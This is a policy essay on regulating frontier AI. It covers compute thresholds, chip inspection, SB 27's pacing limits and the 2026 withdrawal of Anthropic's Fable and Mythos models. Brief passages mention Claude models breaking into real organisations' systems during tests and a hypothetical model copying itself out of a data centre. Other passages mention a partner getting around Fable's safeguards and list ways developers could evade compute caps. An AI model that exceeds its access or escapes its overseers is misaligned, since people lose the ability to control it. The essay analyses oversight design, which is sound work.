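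The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying those two numbers by six gives an estimate of the computation used in training, 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is nearly four times the European threshold of 10^25, but 38% of the Californian threshold of 10^26.

Five months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which matched or beat Llama on most standard tests. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. For 37 billion parameters and DeepSeek's 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the European threshold. An official who mistakenly used all 671 billion would get 6 × 10^25, well over the threshold.

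V3 needed less than a tenth of Llama's compute. This single comparison overstates the usual rate of progress. But even if better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, a developer could match Llama while staying below the European threshold after about 15 months. No fixed threshold can keep catching models of the same ability and also limit the rule to a handful of companies for long. At that rate, a legislature would have to lower the threshold threefold every year to catch the same models, but raise it to cover only a few companies as computing gets cheaper.

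Companies can also improve a model after training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists four ways to get frontier abilities while staying below a threshold: adapting a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model, and using more compute each time the model answers, which requires no extra training.

A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token performs about 200 billion operations for each token it writes, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10^14 operations. If it instead writes 100 attempts of 100,000 tokens each and picks the best, it uses 10,000 times as much compute and may solve a far harder problem, but the number of operations used to train it stays the same. Its owner could do this for five million questions before using as much compute as a single training run at the European threshold.

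Ansari concludes that a threshold is still useful as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. This seems right, and it fits the European approach of letting officials designate a model that falls below the threshold. A threshold works much less well as a hard limit, because developers near it will look for ways to stay under it.

### Whether officials can spot dangerous computing without spying on everyone

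Some critics of compute controls argue that no mechanism can pick out dangerous workloads while protecting everybody else's privacy. If they are right, any serious control over chips will end in mass surveillance.

Inspectors have decent methods for finding large training runs without reading anyone's data. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* describes sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that is busy with an undeclared run would fail to answer in time, and inspectors would learn only whether the chip was in use. If a company used 1% of its chips for a secret run, challenging 300 chips at random would give about a 95% chance of testing at least one chip used in that run.

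A busy chip may be training a model or serving customers. To tell the difference, Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a short fingerprint of the model they are working on. The developer would later have to show which training run each fingerprint came from, and an inspector would repeat a small part of that run to check. Network traffic is another clue. Thousands of chips training one model must constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while chips answering customers' questions mostly work in small groups, so a meter could help distinguish the two by measuring the amount of data without reading it. This clue is getting weaker because modern training often has a model generate millions of practice answers, which looks a lot like serving customers.

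Some recent AI chips can also sign a statement of which program they ran, without revealing the data it processed. An inspector could confirm that a chip had run a declared customer-service model without seeing any customer's messages. The method fails if someone breaks into the protected part of the chip, and researchers have repeatedly defeated similar protections on ordinary processors.

Ansari rated 20 controls on models that are already running, such as monitoring their use or proving which model a company has deployed. The basic technology for 15 of them is in commercial use. But Ansari judged none adequate against a state that runs the model itself and wants to cheat, and anyone who can retrain a model can remove the controls built into it. The ratings depend on one researcher's reading of evidence from four companies. A second person rated seven of the controls, giving five the same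 rating and judging the other two slightly less ready. Ansari also found that privacy is a bigger problem for these controls than for controls on training, because monitoring each request to a model exposes what its users asked.

The critics' case is strongest for small training jobs. Retraining a 100-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of biology text takes about 6 × 10^19 operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the European threshold. An H100 could do that much arithmetic in 17 hours. A meter would show almost the same reading if the text came from cookbooks. Someone would have to inspect the data to tell the two jobs apart, so a government that promised to catch every such biology job would have to inspect everyone's data.

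So the critics are right about dangerous uses but mostly wrong about large training runs. A law that covers only large runs can leave nearly everyone alone, if legislators accept that it will miss some dangers. They would need other measures for small computing jobs, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

### Proposals to slow development without stopping it

A country may want AI to advance more slowly even if every company is honest about its chips. In June 2026 Anthropic said the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The day before, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must decide the rules. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* interpreted Anthropic's report as a call for arms control among many countries.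 The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown. Anthropic did not answer the magazine's questions about how a slowdown would work.

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", to ask the American government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. One signatory, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. For example, if automated research would otherwise raise the yearly gain from ninefold to 81-fold, a limit of 27-fold would be a slowdown in this sense. This would offer very little to people who think today's pace is already reckless.

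In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must slow down so that risk prevention can keep up. In a second essay, in November, he proposed a legally required wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a much stronger new model to help build the next one. He still opposes a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes companies can build it safely.

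Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that the company has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay is short, but it means Giansiracusa was wrong about at least one company.

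How much a wait slows progress depends on how quickly a company could otherwise build the next model:

| Time to build the next model without a wait | Extra time from a 14-day wait | Extra time from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 8% | 50% |
| 60 days | 23% | 150% |
| 10 days | 140% | 900% |

These are upper limits, because engineers can keep working with the old model in the meantime. A wait slows development only a little while people still do much of the research, but it slows development a lot if AI takes over the research and new models start arriving every few days. The wait also gives evaluators time to examine each model before it can influence its successor.

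Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait Anthropic offers absurdly short. He compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He assumes for argument's sake that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach the most dangerous abilities. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. The longer delay would allow some useful safety research, but only if all the leading developers wait.

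### How California's SB 27 would slow the largest developers

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would place two limits on AI companies from April 2027. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains both. The first caps the share of its computing power that a company may spend on frontier AI research and development, including training. The second is a waiting period that runs from the last change to a model's weights. Until it ends, the company may not use the model to speed up frontier research, but may train it further, test it, sell it to customers or use it for safety and security. The draft leaves the percentage and the number of days blank.

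The California bill's limits would apply to companies that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the bill, expects these criteria to cover the five fastest-moving laboratories, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Each company would publish a monthly report on how it divides its computing power, what its models can do, and the results of a survey of how much AI speeds up its staff.

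| Rule | What the company measures | A way around it | Where evasion might show |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cap on research** | Share of computing power spent on frontier research | Record research as customer service | Customers' bills account for too little of the reported use |
| **Waiting period** | Days since the weights last changed | Do the research with a model trained on fewer than 10^25 operations | Logs of which models staff used, and small models that improve suddenly |
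| **$1 billion test** | Yearly spending on research with models above 10^25 operations | Move spending to smaller models | Payroll and chip contracts |

Lifland and colleagues worry most about the exemption for smaller models. They think a newly trained model below 10^25 operations can probably beat the older, larger model that a company would have to use during a wait of several months. The exemption has the same weakness as other training thresholds, and they recommend removing or revising it. A company could also let a start-up do the research with its newest model and then learn the results, since SB 27 would not make the start-up wait.

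The bill also lets each company choose how to count its operations. An H100 can do about twice as many operations a second if it uses less precise arithmetic. Suppose a company gives half its chips to research and half to customers, and runs only the customers' half at the lower precision. Research then uses 50% of the chips but accounts for only 33% of the operations. Counting chip-hours, with a fixed weight for each type of chip, would be much harder to manipulate.

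A percentage cap can be unfair even when everyone counts honestly. In a hypothetical case, one company has a million chips and uses 30% of them for research, while a smaller rival has 400,000 and uses 75%, so each uses 300,000 chips for research. A 40% cap would let the large company increase that number to 400,000 but force the rival to cut it to 160,000. Both could also do more research by buying more chips. Mowshowitz reports that one OpenAI employee has mixed feelings about the bill because of fractional caps.

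The reports would not need independent verification until October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins, and the state's regulator could not audit them before then. Each violation would carry a daily fine of $1 million or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The draft also leaves this percentage blank, although it may matter more than anything else in the bill. By the earlier estimate, skipping a 90-day wait might be worth up to $1.3 billion to a company, so 90 days of $1 million fines, or $90 million, would not deter it. A daily fine of 0.1% of Anthropic's $81 billion annualised revenue would total about $7.3 billion over the same period.

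From July 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services could limit the pace of AI in other ways or require a minimum share of computing power for safety. It would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Focal News reports that the office would review the limits every quarter. Regular reviews are sensible for a technology that changes so fast. But the rule would cover about five companies, so an official who wanted to hurt one of them could look for a percentage that would do it. Fixing the range of permitted limits in the statute would reduce this danger.

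Lifland and colleagues, who have advised one of SB 27's sponsors, hope the bill could provide about an extra year, but call this hope quite optimistic. They also fear that it will come too late, because one of them thinks AI is as likely as not to surpass human AI researchers by May 2027. If Congress adopted the Great American AI Act as drafted, SB 27 might never take effect, because the federal draft could conflict with Californian controls on AI development, according to Newsweek. The SAFE AI Act would instead give the federal government power to limit how fast AI is developed.

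### Agreements between rival states

California cannot slow down Chinese developers. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would use up the US lead over China in about six months, enough time for two 90-day waits. Häggström's six generations would need six such waits, or about 18 months, so the United States would have to stop waiting or persuade China to wait too. This may be slightly too pessimistic, because a company that learns by copying the leader will also slow down when the leader does.

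Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips. This makes sense for the United States because the controls protect the lead that gives it time to wait. The Chinese government, however, may think it is being asked to stay behind. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai accepts that a slowdown would need both countries, but also treats Anthropic's proposal as part of a strategy to strengthen the company's market position.

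Each government would be tempted to cheat, and how strongly depends heavily on how soon the other would notice. Suppose AI improves ninefold a year at full speed and both countries agree to hold it to threefold. A country that secretly continued at full speed would be three times ahead after a year. If inspectors caught it after three months, it would be only about 1.3 times ahead, and its rival could then speed up too. But if automated research had raised full speed to 81-fold a year, three months of cheating would put it about 2.3 times ahead. Countries that want an agreement would therefore do better to develop ways to verify it before AI research becomes fully automated.

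Inspection does not require a world government. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* proposes an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and reports violations but can't punish anyone. National regulators would supervise their own companies, and the agency would check that they did so properly. A companion agreement would give each advanced chip a unique number, record its owners and allow random audits. Only countries with certified regulators could import the chips. This incentive has weakened since the proposal appeared in 2024, because China has been working hard to replace foreign chips with its own. Inspectors could count chips and compare the total with factory records and electricity use, but they would struggle to detect a better algorithm, or chips made secretly and kept on a military base.

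Two rivals can also inspect each other. Under a 1987 treaty banning medium-range missiles, American inspectors spent 13 years outside a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia, while their counterparts watched one in Utah. They could measure and X-ray what came out, but could not move freely inside. AI inspectors could similarly monitor the chips and power going into a data centre without seeing the models. The missile treaty eventually failed. The United States publicly accused Russia of violating it in 2014 and withdrew in 2019, and a five-year response would be far too slow for AI. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union built an enormous secret weapons programme after joining it.

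The United States and China have so far agreed on much less. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they provided no way to check compliance. Amodei welcomed steps the White House took in September 2026 to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is useful in an emergency and would get officials on both sides used to sharing bad news, but it does not slow AI development. China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025. Neither country signed the Paris Call in November 2026.

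The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025 to assess evidence, but the panel has no inspectors. On 23 November 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 in 2027. His office said it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so it is a better place to start than a group of allies, but the compact's outline contains no limit on computing power or the speed of development.

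## How oversight turns into arbitrary power, and what prevents it

A legislature that writes a licence or a cap into law can at least decide how much power officials get. In June 2026 the Trump administration took two AI models off the market without any law about AI, and by August it had a review system for new models but refused to publish the system's rules. The episode is a useful test of the usual safeguards against abuse, because for most of them we can work out which decision they would have changed.

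### The June executive order

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the order President Trump signed on 2 June, gave the leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA). The agency's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of how well they can hack. Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom they and the government select together. The NSA itself breaks into foreign computer systems, so it has its own uses for a model that hacks well.

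Just Security points out that the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and that the order sets no date by which anyone else must get it. Press reports often described the period instead as a review before public release. The order also does not define a trusted partner. Read literally, it would let the government and a developer restrict a model to a favoured group indefinitely. Officials had reportedly planned on 90 days and cut the period to 30 to reassure the industry.

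One clause of the order provides that nothing in the scheme authorises a compulsory licence. Another preserves all of federal agencies' existing powers, and a third provides that the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. The agencies' existing powers soon mattered more than the assurance about licences.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use on 9 June. It was a restricted version of Mythos 5, which the company had not released to the public. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off both models from every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so within hours it switched the models off for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the government had never before used export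 controls to restrict access to an AI model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had described their evidence only verbally.

The Commerce Department had sent an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that an ordinary rule requires. The legal basis for this letter was questionable. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but applied the order to all foreigners. It is also doubtful that answering a customer's question over the internet "exports" a model, since the customer never receives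 its weights or code.

A legal-technology company sued the government on 23 June. A week later the department lifted the controls, and Fable returned on 1 July. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he lifted them after Anthropic agreed to several conditions, including actively looking for security problems. The conditions came out of a private negotiation, so another developer could not have known in advance what it would have to promise.

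On 26 June, while the ban was still in force, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI described the arrangement as a "short-term step" (Mayer Brown, 2026) and did not want it to become the long-term default (RANE, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that this made government approval of new models an established practice.

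### The government's reasons

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, gave the government's side of the June dispute. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, he said, and imposed the controls when it refused.

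If this is right, speed was reasonable, because instructions for getting around a safeguard can spread in hours, while an ordinary rule takes months. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the government's legal case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is exactly the sort of thing they exist to govern. The officials' general worry also came to look sensible in July, when Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. The Center for American Progress, a severe critic, accepts that the June action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

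Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow. Someone had asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and it had found a few minor, already known ones that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. In Tech Policy Press' interview *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, the security expert Alex Stamos said he thought Mythos was probably the best model for finding bugs but far from unbeatable. He also pointed out that the public only ever had Fable.

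A neutral laboratory could probably have settled much of this in a few days by giving Fable and GPT-5.5 the same code. If GPT-5.5 did equally well, banning Fable achieved little. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of Claude. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials were not seriously frightened by the model and wanted to hurt a company they disliked.

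None of this proves retaliation, but the government published no evidence that would have let an outsider tell whether the emergency order was justified or vindictive.

### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework at the end of July and took selected companies through it on 4 August. The White House did not plan to release it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and companies that weren't invited did not know what was in it. The Morning Dispatch's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those with access. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who can read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American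 Progress article, so the two articles give one critic's view.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the documents in August and sued on 1 September. Joe Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the group objects to the executive branch choosing which companies can release their products, and which customers get them, with no oversight from Congress or the public. The government agreed to a narrower request in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government then declined to produce the key documents. It argued that all 60 pages it had found were exempt from disclosure, citing national security and commercial confidentiality among other grounds.

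Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's list of the withheld records. The framework is seven pages long. The only record the government cites on its legal authority is a May draft of the executive order. Another 28 records, dated between 25 June and 17 September, are messages to AI companies identifying partners cleared to use a model before its release. Officials were therefore approving customers the day before OpenAI's limited launch, and more than a month before the framework was finished.

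### CAISI's independence

CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, was the obvious body to check whether Fable was unusually dangerous, but by the autumn it was poorly placed to contradict anyone. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. In November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), cited two anonymous former officials as saying that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

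According to the same story, the centre was already weak. Its director lost the job within days of getting it in April, the replacement resigned after a few months, and an acting director has run the centre since. It has stopped publishing safety reports on particular models. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

Working closer to the president may bring the centre more influence and money, as some people argue, and testers are not much use if no one in power listens to them. But staff who report to the people who want a model banned, or released, will find it harder to deliver an unwelcome result. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed the June decisions on a failure to prepare or hire experts, and called the outcome an "almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reported.

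### How a voluntary scheme becomes coercive

American courts have dealt with this problem before. In the 1950s Rhode Island set up a commission that wrote to book distributors about titles it considered unsuitable for the young. The commission could not ban books, but it mentioned in its letters that it could recommend prosecutions, and a police officer would visit afterwards to ask what the distributor had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled that this was unconstitutional censorship because people do not lightly ignore thinly veiled threats from officials.

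Just Security calls the modern version of this the "chokepoint state". The idea builds on work by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who studied how powerful states exploit their control of chokepoints in financial and information networks. A government that controls something people and companies need, such as federal grants, visas or permission to export, can use it to reward allies and punish enemies, and has less need to pass rules. Early access to the best AI models could become another chokepoint. One law firm was already advising companies to approach agencies "proactively" to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners.

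On this account, large developers join because they get to help write the rules, draw on the state's authority and keep smaller rivals out. This fits the August meetings fairly well but fits June less well, because Just Security was writing before the Commerce Department's letter, and Altman did not sound as if he had just won a privilege.

Fear explains more of what happened in June. OpenAI held GPT-5.6 back for at least 12 days, from 26 June to 8 July. If each month of delay costs $440 million, the earlier estimate for Anthropic, this one cost about $176 million. Suppose that refusing the request might have led to an order keeping the model off the market for six months, at a cost of $2.6 billion. OpenAI would then do better to comply if it put the chance of such an order above about 7%. Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, an estimate that high would not have been unreasonable.

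OpenAI may also have agreed for its own reasons. The America First Policy Institute, which supports the order, sees it as formalizing an existing industry practice, since OpenAI already gave trusted defenders early access to models with strong hacking skills. Anthropic had restricted access to an earlier Mythos model in April without a government order. But Altman's message shows that the request changed OpenAI's plans, and it is hard to see how the company could safely have refused.

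The executive order's promise not to create a licence covers only one section of the order, and Commerce acted under powers that the order left untouched. The June letter therefore did not strictly break the promise, although the Center for American Progress calls it a "stark contradiction". Leaving those powers untouched is a worse problem than a broken promise would be. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), warned that the scheme could become something companies felt obliged to follow. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) goes further, describing it as involuntary preapproval in practice, and the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) treated the letter as a failure to respect the rule of law. These critics usually disagree about regulation, but they made much the same complaint.

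### China's approval system

China openly requires government approval before release, while Washington says it does not. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it offers the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until the end of August.

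The rules also require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers test for this by assembling a bank of questions that should be refused, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. Some of the content the standard covers, such as discrimination, would concern regulators in many countries. But a company must pass the whole assessment to sell its product, so it also has to satisfy the censors.

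The James Madison Institute, an American think tank, warns that the US government could quickly come to resemble China's, even if its initial intentions are justified. A government that controls a company's access to revenue can ask for concessions, which may start with security and later extend to what the company's model says about the president.

China is more open than the United States in one respect. It publishes its rules and lists of the services its regulator has registered, while the White House will not name its trusted partners. But published criteria are not enough to prevent arbitrary power if they concern opinions and no independent court can strike them down. American courts can strike down such criteria, and there is no public evidence that officials asked OpenAI or Anthropic to change their models' politics in June. However, Trump has already ordered federal agencies not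 to buy "woke" AI.

### Limits that Congress could set in advance

**Criteria in statute.** Congress has not defined when an AI model is too dangerous to sell. Suppose it had allowed a ban only if a model gave much more help with a serious cyberattack than any model already on the market. The Commerce Department would have had to compare Fable with GPT-5.5 before writing to Anthropic. If Anthropic was right that Fable did not give much more help, the department could not have sent the letter. However, legislators may fail to foresee a new kind of danger, and foreign governments could learn from a public standard what worries US officials. Officials could limit the second problem by publishing the standard but keeping the test questions secret.

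**Narrow coverage.** The June order applied to every foreigner in the world. An order limited to the military-intelligence users covered by the regulation that Commerce cited would have let almost all customers keep access. It would also have spared the foreign researchers whom, as Rozenshtein points out, Anthropic might have needed to fix the fault. But it would have been easier to evade, because a spy can borrow an American's account. It might have been better to restrict the dangerous function. Anthropic could have stopped Fable from analysing other people's code for a week while it continued to answer other requests.

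**A bar on judging lawful speech** would not have changed any publicly known step, but it would give a company something to cite if an official ever asked for a friendlier chatbot. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any system for licensing weights should include free-speech protections even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. The drawback is that a regulator could do little about a model that was dangerous because it was skilled at manipulating people, a risk that Google DeepMind's safety framework covers. The bar is probably still worth having, since an official with power over persuasive speech would have power over election campaigns.

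### Reasons, deadlines and judges

**Written reasons.** Commerce could have written a page or two describing the technique, the harm it expected and why Fable was worse than its rivals. This might have taken a day, and Anthropic would then have known what to fix and a later reader could have checked the claim. A public explanation could have pointed hackers to the flaw, so the sensitive part would have had to go in a secret annex for a few employees with security clearance.

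OpenAI could tell its customers only that it hoped to release GPT-5.6 more widely "in the coming weeks". A legal deadline for the officials' decision would have given customers a date. It would also have forced officials to decide before they felt ready, which is dangerous if the tests are still unclear, as the history of thalidomide shows.

**Court review.** The 2018 export-control statute exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from most of the ordinary court review of agency action. Anthropic could still have argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but those claims are harder to win. With a right to a prompt hearing, it could have made the government show a judge the evidence about Fable. American criminal courts have had procedures for classified evidence since 1980, so secrecy is a smaller obstacle than officials tend to suggest. Delay and judges'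 deference to the government are larger obstacles. Judges know little about AI safeguards and usually trust the government on national security, so a judge might well have upheld the June order, at least for the first week.

### Who tests and who decides

**Separation of tester from decider.** In June the evidence came from a private company, reportedly one that invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power, and the officials who acted on the evidence also judged how serious it was. Under the executive order, the NSA runs the tests and makes the designation. If CAISI had independently repeated the demonstration and reported the result to Anthropic and Commerce on the same day, the two sides would at least have argued from the same facts. Repeating it would have taken a few days and shown a possible attack to more people.

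Protecting the centre's director from dismissal would be difficult, because the Supreme Court held in *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020) that the president may remove the single head of a powerful agency at will. A legal duty to publish each test result by a fixed date might work better, because it does not depend on who is in charge. Congress could allow a short delay while a company repairs a flaw.

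Several agencies took part in the events of 2026, including Commerce, the Treasury and the NSA, but they all answer to the president, so they offered little protection against a president with a grudge. A second opinion has to come from a body that does not answer to the president, such as a court or an independent board. Suppose a ban needs the agreement of two independent bodies, each with a 10% chance of acting out of spite. The chance that both do is only 1%. But if each also has a 20% chance of missing a real danger, there is a 36% chance that at least one will miss it and block a justified ban. A sensible law might therefore let one body order a short suspension and require two for anything longer.

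### Expiry dates and published statistics

Expiry dates make orders less useful as threats. The letter to Anthropic was threatening mostly because it had no known end date. If the law had ended any such order after 14 days, refusing the government's request would have exposed OpenAI to a possible loss of about $205 million, while accepting it would have cost $176 million. OpenAI would then have had reason to give in only if it thought an order was at least 86% likely. The drawback is that an order may expire before the danger has passed.

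Officials can also keep an order in force indefinitely by renewing it whenever it is about to expire. Under a 1976 law, American national emergencies lapse after a year unless the president extends them, and presidents have kept the one declared over Iran in 1979 in force for more than 45 years. The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress should be able to override a restriction on a model. Since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), however, Congress can cancel an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. A safer rule would let the order lapse unless the government persuades a judge to extend it.

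**Published statistics.** The center imagines an administration giving the Republican National Committee, but not its Democratic counterpart, early access to a model before an election. No outsider could currently detect this. Quarterly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and how many partners it refused would have revealed the approvals of June and July without naming a customer. With only about six companies, readers could often guess which one a figure concerned. They still wouldn't learn which partners were refused, so a bipartisan congressional committee would need to see the names.

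All ten safeguards protect a company only from the power to which they apply. A president who found a new AI law too demanding could leave it unused and go back to export controls, as the administration did ten days after disclaiming any licence requirement. The July version of the FRONTIER Act dealt with this by making its own procedure the only way to restrict a model over catastrophic risk. The Center for American Progress would apply disclosure and court review to any restriction, whichever law the government relied on.

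### Whether emergencies need discretion

Defenders of executive power reply that emergencies leave no time for these procedures. Even John Locke, who objected to government by arbitrary decree, thought rulers needed some freedom to act for the public good without waiting for the law, because legislatures are slow and cannot foresee everything. If a model were copying itself out of a company's data centre, few people would want an official to spend hours writing up findings before acting.

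But most of the safeguards can come after the first order, so that they don't delay it. Under American surveillance law, the attorney general can start monitoring a suspected foreign agent at once in an emergency but must apply to a special court within seven days. Under a similar rule, Commerce could have sent its letter on 12 June and would have had to give a judge its reasons by 19 June, 11 days before it lifted the controls. The surveillance court normally hears only the government, but this judge should also hear the company.

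The need for secrecy also fades. In June there was good reason not to describe a possible attack on a model that hundreds of millions of people could use. It is much harder to see why the government still could not release any of its seven-page framework four months after Fable returned.

Officials could still abuse an emergency power like this. By the earlier estimate, a week under a mistaken order would cost a developer about $100 million, and a hostile official could issue a new order each time the last one expired. The law could forbid a second order based on the same evidence and require the government to compensate the company if a judge found that the first order had no reasonable basis.
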